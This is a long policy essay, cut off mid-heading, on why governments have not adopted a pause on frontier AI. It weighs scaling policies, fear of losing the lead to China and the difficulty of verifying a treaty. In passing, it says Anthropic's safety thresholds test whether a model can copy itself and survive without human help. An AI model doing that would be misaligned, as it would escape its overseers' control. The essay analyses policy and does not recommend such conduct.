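# Why governments have not taken up an AI pause: the explanations that compete with scaling-policy framing

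## How governments have treated proposals to pause AI, and what needs explaining

An AI pause is a temporary halt to training AI systems more capable than today's, lasting for a set time or until set conditions are met. Developers train a model by running vast amounts of data through specialised chips, often for months, and only a handful of companies can afford to do this for "frontier" models, the most capable in existence. Supporters of a pause fear that more capable models could escape human control or help people make weapons, and that the methods for preventing this are not ready. Campaigners and researchers have asked for a pause since 2023, and some AI companies have recently asked for a slowdown, but no major government has adopted a pause.

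Several explanations compete for why governments have not taken up an AI pause. According to one, a general pause came to look unnecessary because of the safety rules that companies began publishing in September 2023, under which a developer promises to stop only if its models cross a stated danger threshold. Testing that claim requires care with the word "pause", which people on all sides have used for quite different things.

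### What counts as a pause

A moratorium is a pause imposed by law or treaty. A pause is unilateral if it binds one country and coordinated if the main AI-developing countries accept it together. A pause can end on a set date (a timed pause) or depend on some finding about the technology (a conditional pause).

Conditional pauses also differ in whether the condition determines when the pause ends or when it starts. In the first kind, development stops now and resumes only once the people who want to build have shown that it is safe. In the second, development continues until a test finds a danger.

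In September 2023, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposed a conditional pause among companies rather than countries. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones. The other developers receive notice and stop similar work. They all resume only after the developer has analysed the danger and put safeguards in place. Alaga and Schuett described four versions, which rely on public pressure alone, an agreement among companies, a shared auditor or a legal duty. Only the legal duty would make the scheme a moratorium. They said the trigger was a main difference between their scheme and a general moratorium. They also cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that laboratories should pause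 if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The specialists surveyed therefore came close to agreeing on stopping when there is evidence of danger, which cannot be said of stopping at once.

### The open letter of 2023 and the superintelligence statement

The first prominent call for an immediate pause was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange it quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols,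 subject to outside audit. Policymakers would set up AI regulators, track large pools of computing power and settle liability for harm. The institute counts 31,810 signatures.

The six-month term had few defenders even among those who signed. *Pause For Thought*, a review of a 2023 debate among people who all considered AI dangerous, reports that the organisers could find nobody to argue for it. Most people in that circle expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next large training run anyway, so the pause might have no effect. Chips would also keep improving during the pause, and developers might then make a sudden leap when it ended rather than advance gradually, a problem known as compute overhang. A minister who asked this group in 2023 what it wanted would have heard several incompatible answers. Some participants wanted to save the pause until just before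 dangerous systems arrived, while others wanted it to last until a regulator was in place, wanted a total stop, or thought any pause would backfire.

In late 2025 the same institute launched a statement asking for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The earlier call had set a fixed period, but this prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Steve Bannon. The number of signatories has since passed 134,000. Hardin also cites a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop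 superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute released the poll alongside its campaign, so it is better evidence of what campaigners could show politicians than of settled public opinion.

By the definitions above, this is a call for a conditional moratorium, in which the condition determines when it ends. It is narrower than the 2023 letter because a company could keep training stronger models as long as they fell short of superintelligence. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, denied that it was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and called it a requirement for adequate safety measures. The drafters kept the text to one sentence and did not specify how a regulator would tell in advance that a training run was going to produce superintelligence.

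### Scaling policies and their entry into government language

A scaling policy is a company's own published rule that ties further development or release of its AI systems to danger thresholds and safeguards. It is also called a "responsible scaling policy" or "frontier safety framework". "Scaling" here means making AI systems more capable, usually by training them with more computing power.

Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, put the first scaling policy into effect on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed its models of the time at level 2, meaning that they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it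 succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing whether a model can copy itself and survive without human help. Each higher level required stricter security and controls on use. Anthropic committed to pausing scaling or delaying release whenever its ability to build models outpaced its ability to meet the safeguards for their level, a commitment it changed in 2026. It also wrote that its goal was "not to prohibit development of these models" but to make their use safe.

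A week later, METR, the testing organisation that had advised Anthropic and was then called ARC Evals, published a general account of the idea, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). In METR's view, a good policy sets out which observations would show that it is unsafe to continue, which protections are needed, how the developer will test, what it will do if a model crosses a limit, and how outsiders can check. METR designed the idea to appeal both to people who want a moratorium and to people who think it too early to worry, since development would halt if dangerous capabilities appeared and otherwise continue. This depends on tests detecting the danger in time, and METR admitted that the science of such tests was very new. It also suggested that a developer might in some scenarios carry on past its own limits if it judged other companies' continued scaling to be unacceptably risky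 and had exhausted other remedies, provided that it told its staff and the authorities that continuing was no longer safe.

British officials took up the idea within weeks. In September 2023 the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies for their safety policies ahead of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the first intergovernmental meeting on the subject. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) reproduces answers the company had sent by letter on 5 October, about two weeks after the first scaling policy took effect. The first heading is "Responsible Capability Scaling".

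The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) brought the term "responsible capability scaling" into public use in Britain on 27 October. The guide describes what a company's safety policy might contain, and responsible capability scaling is the first of its nine processes. It has seven practices: assess risks before building or releasing a model, set risk thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards at each threshold, adapt them to the stage of release, prepare to pause if a model reaches a threshold without the safeguards, share the results with governments and other companies, and hold named people accountable. The document therefore includes a pause, but one that the company carries out itself. Officials added that the guide was not government policy and that companies were best placed to judge which practices applied to them. On the same day, the UK government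 published replies from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

Companies and governments influenced each other, and governments had ideas of their own when they encountered the company term. Anthropic credited METR and the researcher Paul Christiano for the framework, but it also credited "emerging government policy proposals" in Britain, the European Union and the United States.

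### The scaling-policy explanation

The scaling-policy explanation is that governments passed over a pause because scaling policies made continuing AI development under certain conditions look like the responsible choice. In the autumn of 2023, people described this mechanism in much the same way even though they disagreed about whether it would be a good thing.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped to draft its policy, wrote in October 2023 that scaling policies were pauses "done right". He argued that a pause with no condition for ending it is a permanent stop, which he thought unrealistic for the time being, so people who want a pause should campaign to have their condition for ending it written into scaling policies. He found pause advocacy too vague for governments to act on, whereas a scaling policy was a concrete request. He also thought it was easier to grant, because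 companies and governments will more readily give up possible future gains than gains they already enjoy. In his plan, voluntary policies would come first. Governments would see them working, turn them into binding rules, and eventually block any model that might be capable of seizing control until its developer could show that it understood the model's inner workings.

Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, replied that what matters is that a pause happens and that nobody lifts it before someone has demonstrated that the risk is gone. The 2023 letter, he wrote, was a response to the race to build ever larger systems without reasonable assurance of safety, not to any particular capability. He objected to the presumption that a company's pause would be short and would end once the right safeguards were ready, because there might be no such safeguards for the next generation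 of models. A company that pauses until it believes its model is safe also faces the competitive pressure that drives the race, which discourages stopping and encourages restarting early. He wanted developers to prove safety to an outside body before they proceeded. The two men agreed that conditions should govern development, but disagreed over whether developers should build or wait by default, and over who should judge whether the conditions are met.

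Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had long warned of human extinction from AI, made a related complaint when he reviewed the policies companies had sent to the British government. He thought no scaling of frontier AI was responsible at present, though he welcomed companies writing down when they would stop as a first step. He ranked asking for company policies well below other government measures, such as capping computing power, monitoring chips and planning for when tests show danger and smaller groups are close behind the leaders.

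Jack Stilgoe, a scholar of science policy, raised a different objection in *Figuring on Biggering*. He thought the catastrophic risks were imaginary and was not asking for a pause. He argued that companies' framing of an issue "can’t just be imported into policy", because the builders of a technology have every incentive to put off a proper assessment of its risks, and because many of those risks come from how widely people use it, not from its technical capability. His testimony helps to show that a critic with no stake in the pause saw the framing move from companies to government as it happened, but it is not evidence about whether a pause would have fared better without that framing.

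Some backers of scaling policies worried about the same effect. METR edited its account on 26 October 2023 after readers feared it would seem to present conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate, global and reliable pause. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) conceded that calling scaling "responsible" could give a false sense of security. He believed that a lasting, global and enforced pause that included computing hardware would reduce risk more than scaling policies could, but thought it unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger. One of his readers predicted that the public would take "responsible scaling" to mean that pushing ahead was as safe as possible.

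The explanation depends on three claims. First, governments must have known of scaling policies and used the idea, which the British papers establish for one government. Second, governments must have treated the idea as an answer to the worry behind a pause. The fifth practice in the British guide suggests this but does not prove it. Third, at least one government must have been more likely to take up a pause if scaling policies had not existed. This third claim is the weakest. Christiano wrote that he had mostly seen and promoted voluntary policies where the likely alternative was less action, not more. If that was generally the case, scaling policies added to what would otherwise have been done and did not displace stronger action. This is an advocate's impression, but the critics offered only their own expectations against it.

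The leading advocates of scaling policies did not ask governments to stand back either. Amodei (2023), in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, told officials that scaling policies were a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which stood to gain from rules modelled on its own. Even so, a government that treated scaling policies as a reason to do nothing was going against what their best-known author had told it.

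### Three kinds of neglect

Saying that governments "neglected" a pause can mean three things. A government may never have put a pause on its agenda, which political scientists call a non-decision. It may have considered a pause and refused. Or it may have replaced the proposal with a conditional pause, tied to thresholds that nobody had yet crossed.

The Bletchley summit shows how hard it can be to tell these outcomes apart. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises the first day's discussions. Its summary of the session on losing control of AI mentions greater restrictions on, or "potentially even a pause in, some aspects of frontier AI development", and adds that the value of such measures would depend on governments stopping bad actors from getting round them. The summary records no refusal. But Britain published these notes as the summit's chair, not as its own policy,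 and a remark at a roundtable doesn't show that a cabinet considered a pause. Responsible capability scaling, by contrast, had a whole session, chaired by Donelan. The session's title, on what developers should do "to scale capability responsibly", took scaling for granted. Even there, participants noted a continuing debate about how far to scale and agreed that company policies could not replace regulation. Of the three outcomes, replacement fits this material best, at least for Britain in late 2023.

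Each outcome calls for a different explanation. Ignorance, or a request too vague to act on, could keep a pause off the agenda without anyone making a decision. A refusal implies that someone weighed the drawbacks and found them too great. Replacement requires an available substitute, and scaling policies are most useful for explaining this outcome. They cannot explain how governments responded in the six months between the open letter and September 2023, when no company had yet published one. Governments also differ, and a cause that influenced the British government in 2023 may not have influenced the US government two years later.

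Causes can work in sequence as well. A government might have ruled out a pause for some other reason and then adopted the language of responsible scaling because it wanted something to offer in its place. Its documents would look much the same as if scaling policies had changed its mind. Five rival explanations could supply that other reason, or could account for the outcome alone:

- The China explanation: governments feared that a pause would hand the lead in AI to China.
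- The verification explanation: they doubted that anyone could check whether the parties to a pause were keeping it.
- The growth explanation: they wanted the economic gains from AI and saw a pause as a threat to them.
- The lobbying explanation: AI companies and their investors pressed them not to restrict development.
- The Paris explanation: the AI summit in Paris in February 2025 turned international discussion away from safety, and with it the setting in which a pause might have come up.

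## The argument that a pause would hand the lead to China

American officials openly argue that a pause would hand the lead to China. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, Speaker of the House of Representatives, said the US could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its competitive edge to China (Reuters, cited in Qi 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). President Trump refused calls for a slowdown the same month, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, cited in Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, thought the US was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and concluded that "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours, *China’s AI runs on American chips*).

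Spelled out, the reasoning has four premises:

- China would not pause if the United States did.
- Chinese developers would then catch up with American ones, or overtake them.
- The country with the most capable AI gains a decisive military and economic advantage.
- Losing that advantage to China would be worse than the risks of continuing.

The conclusion needs all four, and it concerns a unilateral pause. In a coordinated pause, China would stop too and so could not catch up. An official who still objects must have another reason, such as doubt that verification would catch China cheating, or a desire to widen the American lead rather than freeze it. Fear of falling behind China can therefore explain why a government would not pause alone, but it does much less to explain why no government proposed a joint pause.

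Johnson was answering a proposal for one country to pause alone, which is narrower than what campaigners have mostly asked for since the open letter of 2023. He also said that AI companies can regulate themselves, and his statement does not show whether this or competition with China mattered more to him.

### Beijing's position

The Chinese government has given no sign that it would pause if the United States did, but it has not publicly refused a joint pause. People in the American debate can easily overlook this difference.

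Beijing's most direct response came on 14 September 2026, after Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called on AI companies to slow down. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, told reporters that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound global governance of AI, and that all parties should promote AI's open and inclusive development. Guo dismissed the American talk of slowing down, but in the remarks Qi reports, he did not say how Beijing would answer an offer for both sides to slow down.

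Qi's article appeared in the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, and the commentators in it were blunter. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that a country finding it harder to keep its lead wants everyone else to slow down, and predicted that no company would really do so. Li Yong, of a Chinese trade association, called the safety argument a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming edge. None of these people makes policy, but their remarks are evidence that the Party is content to see American slowdown talk described in print as a way to contain China.

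The suspicion has some basis. Amodei's proposal came with demands for tighter controls on chip exports to China and for action against Chinese companies that train on American models. A freeze at present levels would also leave China in second place, so Beijing has a reason to dislike a coordinated pause whatever it thinks of the risks.

In his speeches, President Xi Jinping has focused on who gets to use AI and who writes the rules. At the 2025 Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, he proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation that could set governance rules, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. In Shanghai in July 2026, he praised open-source AI and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For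 All'* (2026). A body with power to set rules could in principle limit AI development, but neither outlet reports that Xi proposed such a limit.

China's record at home is more mixed than this argument suggests. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy think tank, the Communist Party reasserted control over technology companies and restricted them from 2020 to late 2022, then loosened the restrictions to revive growth. Beijing has therefore held back its own industry before, but its aim was political control rather than safety from advanced AI, and it changed course when the economy weakened and China needed to catch up. That precedent suggests China would be least likely to restrain its developers while it believed it was behind.

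### The US–China dialogue and Trump's statement at APEC

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a US-China dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next meeting was due by November. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither side had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each would tell the other.

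Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, before a meeting planned for the APEC summit in Shenzhen. He expected the two countries to exchange good practice in evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and in keeping human judgment in command of the technology. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A government can do all of this without slowing the training of any model, and neither the September announcement nor Bessent's speech includes a promise by either side to slow down. Shared testing methods might one day help the two governments agree on what would justify a halt, but neither had proposed that further step.

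Trump had declined to slow down alone, and he then opposed international regulation too. At the APEC leaders' meeting on 19 November, he called AI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports that he added, "we oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". He said this in China, hours before a planned meeting with Xi and Vladimir Putin, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*.

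This statement does not fit the China explanation well. Global rules would bind Chinese developers as well as American ones, so the fear that China would race ahead of a restrained America is not a reason to reject them. Trump spoke of American leadership and of "extraordinary prosperity and growth". Those reasons fit a wish to extend the lead, or the growth explanation, at least as well as a fear of losing to China. He may also have had reasons he did not state in the speech, such as doubt that China would follow global rules.

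### How far behind China is

Two well-known measures of the gap between American and Chinese AI appear to contradict each other. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the gap in model performance had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026 (Business Today, 2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

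A lead that looks small in test scores may still represent months of work. On Epoch's index, which combines many tests, DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, scored 144.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from the same month, scored 152.0, about 5% more. But OpenAI's o3 had already scored 146.8 in April, seven and a half months before DeepSeek-V3.2, although the error margins of the o3 and DeepSeek scores overlap. Time is a more useful measure of the lead than scores when judging a pause, since a pause also lasts for months.

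Sacks's June figure of six to nine months, reported in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), is close to Epoch's average. So people who think the United States cannot safely slow down and many who think it can are using similar estimates. They disagree about what would happen to the gap if American companies changed their pace.

Whether a pause would hand China the lead depends largely on how much of China's progress relies on American progress. One way Chinese companies can benefit from American work is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. American companies now spend more than half their computing resources on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and distillation lets a follower copy much of the result cheaply. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes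 an experiment in which training a small DeepSeek model on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. Anthropic says that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

### ChinaTalk's estimate of what a slowdown would cost

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, used this dependence in December 2026 to ask what would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed down. It prefers to call the dependence "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind the leader. Besides distilling American models, Chinese laboratories can wait for specialised training data to become cheap, adopt methods that American laboratories have proved, and pick up ideas from published research, gossip or theft.

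ChinaTalk's estimate starts from Epoch's gap of about seven months and uses work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, to calculate what the gap would be without distillation. IFP estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. On past trends, that advantage alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP also estimates, partly from DeepSeek's distillation experiments, that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk concludes that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work.

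ChinaTalk suspects the true gap is larger. Epoch dates models by their public release, and American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. The newsletter adds two months to the gap for this, but that is a personal estimate and is not included in its headline range.

It then considers two ways of slowing down. In one, the government limits companies' computing power or their use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to give up a chunk of the American lead, but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the one before, so a large cut in computing power reduces capability by much less. If the sixteenfold advantage in IFP's figures is worth 13 months, each of its four doublings is worth a little over three. American laboratories that gave up half their computing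 power would therefore lose about three months. This estimate leaves out a ban on automated research, whose effect is much harder to measure in months.

In the other scenario, companies keep building at full speed but test each new model for longer before releasing it. If drafting is worth six months to China and American companies delay their releases by six months, Chinese laboratories lose six months of new models to learn from. The real gap might stay the same or even widen. ChinaTalk grants that delaying releases doesn't slow the growth of capabilities and so isn't the kind of slowdown that worries people. It thinks American companies would lose revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese rivals.

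Neither scenario is a pause, so the reasoning only partly applies to one. If American laboratories stopped training stronger models but kept selling their existing ones, Chinese laboratories could keep learning from those models until they caught up. That would take about seven months at the recent pace, or about nine with ChinaTalk's allowance for unreleased models. If the United States cut off every channel at once, it would take closer to 13 months, based on IFP's estimate. The six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter would therefore have used up most of a typical lead, and a pause of a year or more without China would probably have used up all of it. On these numbers, the premise that China would catch up is sound for a long unilateral pause but weak for the milder slowdowns that American companies were discussing in late 2026.

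Overtaking the Americans would be harder than catching up. Once Chinese laboratories drew level, they would have nobody to follow and would have to advance with far less computing power than the Americans had used. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, reportedly told his AI staff that distilling Claude could close the gap but would make it difficult to surpass the original. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese outlet's paraphrase of his remarks, which he made when he banned the practice. American companies would also come out of a pause with more chips than their Chinese rivals. Critics of the 2023 letter feared a leap at the end of a pause, and that leap might restore much of the American lead, though with some loss of safety.

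#### How far to trust the numbers

There is little evidence for the estimate of how much China gains by following the leader, as ChinaTalk acknowledges. The estimate also has less independent support than it seems. The *Hindustan Times* article cites Saif Khan for the view that the gap could almost double without distillation, but Khan has written on these questions for IFP, so his figure is probably not independent of the one ChinaTalk uses.

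Other specialists credit Chinese laboratories with more of their own progress. The China scholar Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that distillation improves models only to a limited extent and does not fully explain what these laboratories have achieved. He pointed to innovations that American researchers recognise as genuine. Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, denies that distillation produced the gains in its Kimi K3 model. Developers that are behind also do not always need a rival's outputs to catch up. Epoch AI cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. If Chinese laboratories are more self-sufficient than IFP assumes, holding back American models would slow them less.

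The gap was also changing because of a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, which restricts overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. IFP had put such rentals at nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips at a further fifth, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that Zhipu's next flagship model was already late, and that Moonshot's major releases might come more than a year apart instead of every six months if it lost all its overseas computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives an estimate that the lag could reach nine months. Chinese companies have stockpiles, possible new suppliers in other countries and improving chips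 from Huawei, so the effect may not last, but while it does, the United States has more room to slow down than Sacks's remark implies.

### Whether the lead is worth the risk

The best argument that a lead matters is about hacking. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* points out that cyberattacks have no equivalent of the nuclear stalemate, in which each side can destroy the other. If attackers with better models could reliably break into systems that weaker models defend, the leading country could wreck its rival's banks and the rival could not respond in kind. Anthropic also argues that whoever leads can shape the rules and norms that govern AI, so democracies must lead.

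The hacking argument requires a large and sustained lead, and it may fail if AI helps defenders more than attackers. A seven-month gap may not be large enough. Power also depends on how widely a country uses AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes China's strategy as "fast follow", which means accepting a lag in models for about ten years while catching up in chips, and meanwhile building AI into factories, robots and weapons faster than the Americans do. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) also describes two countries with different goals, with China ahead in physical AI and working towards a self-reliant chip industry. If these accounts are right, a lead of a few months at the frontier matters less than the word "race" suggests.

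If AI systems became able to improve themselves very quickly, a lead of a few months could be decisive, because the leading laboratory might pull so far ahead that nobody could catch it. But this is also the situation in which its builders are most likely to lose control of the system, and that risk is the main reason people want a pause. An official who cites rapid self-improvement to show that the lead matters has to accept that it also makes continuing more dangerous. The comparison in the last premise then depends on whether a superintelligence in Chinese hands would be worse than one that nobody controls, which estimates of China's lag in months cannot settle.

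Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, makes the fullest scholarly case against the race argument. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the belief that states should give up safety rules to win the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that its three assumptions are false. The first is that a lead will last, but he says the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The second is that rules slow innovation, but he finds that clear rules often reduce uncertainty and attract investment. The third is that faster development makes a country safer, but in his view it spreads tools for cyberattack and biological weapons and ends with systems that nobody can control.

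Abiri's case applies only in part to a pause. The finding that good rules need not slow companies down does not support a policy whose purpose is to slow them down. Astral Codex Ten's claim that safety rules cost too little to affect the race does not support a pause either, for the same reason. Abiri's point about lasting leads also conflicts with ChinaTalk's view. If capabilities spread as quickly as he says, the lead is hardly worth protecting, but China would also catch up soon after an American halt. ChinaTalk argues that the lead can survive some slowing because it rests on computing power, which would make it more durable than Abiri allows. A defender of a pause can use either argument but not both. Epoch has recorded a short lag that has persisted since 2023, which fits ChinaTalk's view somewhat better.

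Some people who take the race seriously value a lead because a country can later give up some of it for safety. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want to extend the American lead to gain time for managing risks and leverage in negotiations. They would slow development only if automated AI research crossed a danger threshold, and even then by steering companies towards safer work instead of stopping them. Noahpinion likewise expects China to cooperate on safety more readily if the United States is comfortably ahead. On this view, competition with China is compatible with a conditional pause, but only if someone eventually judges the lead large enough.

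### A real cause, a self-fulfilling belief or a pretext

Observers who agree on China's lag still disagree about what the race argument does in politics.

The case that the China argument truly restrains governments rests partly on Amodei, who wants AI development to go more slowly and so has less motive than most of his peers to exaggerate the obstacles. Yet he too writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries. American policy also imposes costs on American business to protect that lead. The November rule on overseas data centres takes customers away from firms that run on Nvidia's chips, and a government that talked about China only to please its technology industry would have little reason to impose such a rule. But Washington also approved the sale to China of Nvidia's H200, a less advanced chip, which is hard to reconcile with the view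 that every month counts.

Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, thinks the fear of losing the lead to China no longer matches the facts. On a visit to Washington, several people told her that the US should get further ahead so that it would feel comfortable slowing down. She asked how far would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she goes through advantages that Americans attribute to China and finds that most would not matter during a slowdown. For instance, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to turn it into computing power. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

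If no lead is ever big enough, the fear that China will race can also help cause it to race. Americans who expect China to race tighten chip controls and push their own companies forward. Chinese commentators see the controls and conclude that talk of slowing down is a trick. Americans then take this hostility as confirmation of what they expected. The measures Amodei recommends to make a slowdown safe for the United States could therefore make China less likely to join one. This mechanism is plausible, but the exchange of September 2026 shows only its first steps, and Beijing might well have refused even without such provocation.

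The best support for the view that the race is a pretext is that American companies were using China to argue against regulation years before anyone proposed an AI pause. Testifying to the Senate in 2018 after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned that restricting work on technologies such as facial recognition would leave the US behind Chinese competitors. In 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI war". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* collects such episodes. It quotes the China specialist Samm Sacks, who says it is an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to anything gets it done. Abiri also thinks the idea of a race survives because it suits companies that want freedom from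 oversight and politicians who want a simple story.

These episodes show that companies found the argument useful, but not that officials disbelieved it. The article in *Transformer* accepts that some of the argument's promoters have legitimate concerns. The argument's age also suggests that nobody invented it to defeat a pause, since by 2023 it was already a familiar reply that politicians could use against any proposed restriction.

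The belief that a pause would hand the lead to China can explain why governments did not pause even if it is mistaken. Qian's evidence undermines the belief as a justification for their decision, but not as a cause of it. The explanation fails only if the race is a pretext, because the real cause would then be growth or lobbying. The American record suggests that officials sincerely fear losing the lead but apply that fear selectively, since they invoke it against restrictions on AI companies more consistently than they act on it in decisions about chip sales.

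### Governments that are not in the lead

In its simple form, the argument that a pause would hand the lead to China doesn't apply to most governments, because they have no lead to lose. Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea are in this position, and they did not adopt a pause either.

The argument can apply indirectly to governments outside the United States, which may want their ally to stay ahead of China or may not want to oppose it. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Britain, India, Japan and South Korea, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains. Asianet Newsable describes it as a response to the new era of "superintelligence". The signatories were plainly choosing a side in the technological contest, but a promise to secure supply chains does not show that any of them had considered a pause and rejected it out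 of fear of China. The declaration also came three years after the first calls for a pause, too late to explain how these governments first responded.

Governments outside the US-China contest have simpler reasons for not acting. A pause by a country without frontier developers would stop almost nothing, whatever China did. Some of these governments also hope to catch up. The European Commission's 2025 action plan, which Abiri cites, aims to make Europe "a global leader in AI". That puts Europe in competition with the United States as much as with China, and the goal is hard to separate from economic growth. Britain is a partial exception because much of Google DeepMind is based there, which gives it a stake in frontier development to protect.

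China has not paused either, and because it is behind the United States, fear of losing a lead cannot explain why. Its officials could fear instead that a pause would lock in the American lead. This would give them a reason to refuse even a coordinated pause, to which the American argument does not apply.

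## Doubt that a pause could be verified

Doubt that each side could tell whether the other had stopped might explain why governments passed over a coordinated pause. Fear of losing the lead to China explains it poorly. Verification means checking compliance without relying on trust. People who say that a pause could not be verified may mean that inspectors would miss cheating, that nobody could punish it, or that it would be discovered too late. Nuclear negotiators kept these problems separate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites a 1989 US government assessment of START, the treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. The assessment distinguished three tasks: gathering information, judging how much any cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time.

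### A draft agreement

A treaty's terms determine what inspectors would have to check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text written for MIRI. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its governing council. The treaty would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and would require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Companies could keep running their existing models.

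The treaty's limits would forbid training runs of a size that companies have already completed, such as the one for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The drafters set the limit low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because methods improve every year, so the same amount of computing yields more capability. Because of those improvements, they would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or that undermines the monitoring.

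The draft also prohibits keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored buildings. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that specialists use as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The low limit makes sense given how quickly larger groups of chips could reach the banned level. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. At 40% of that speed, 16 chips would take about five years to reach the banned level, while 1,000 would take about a month.

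Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign their proposed agreement soon. They suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, which is how arms control has usually developed. They also accept that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, end the American lead, expose sensitive information to inspectors and cost industry money.

### Finding the chips

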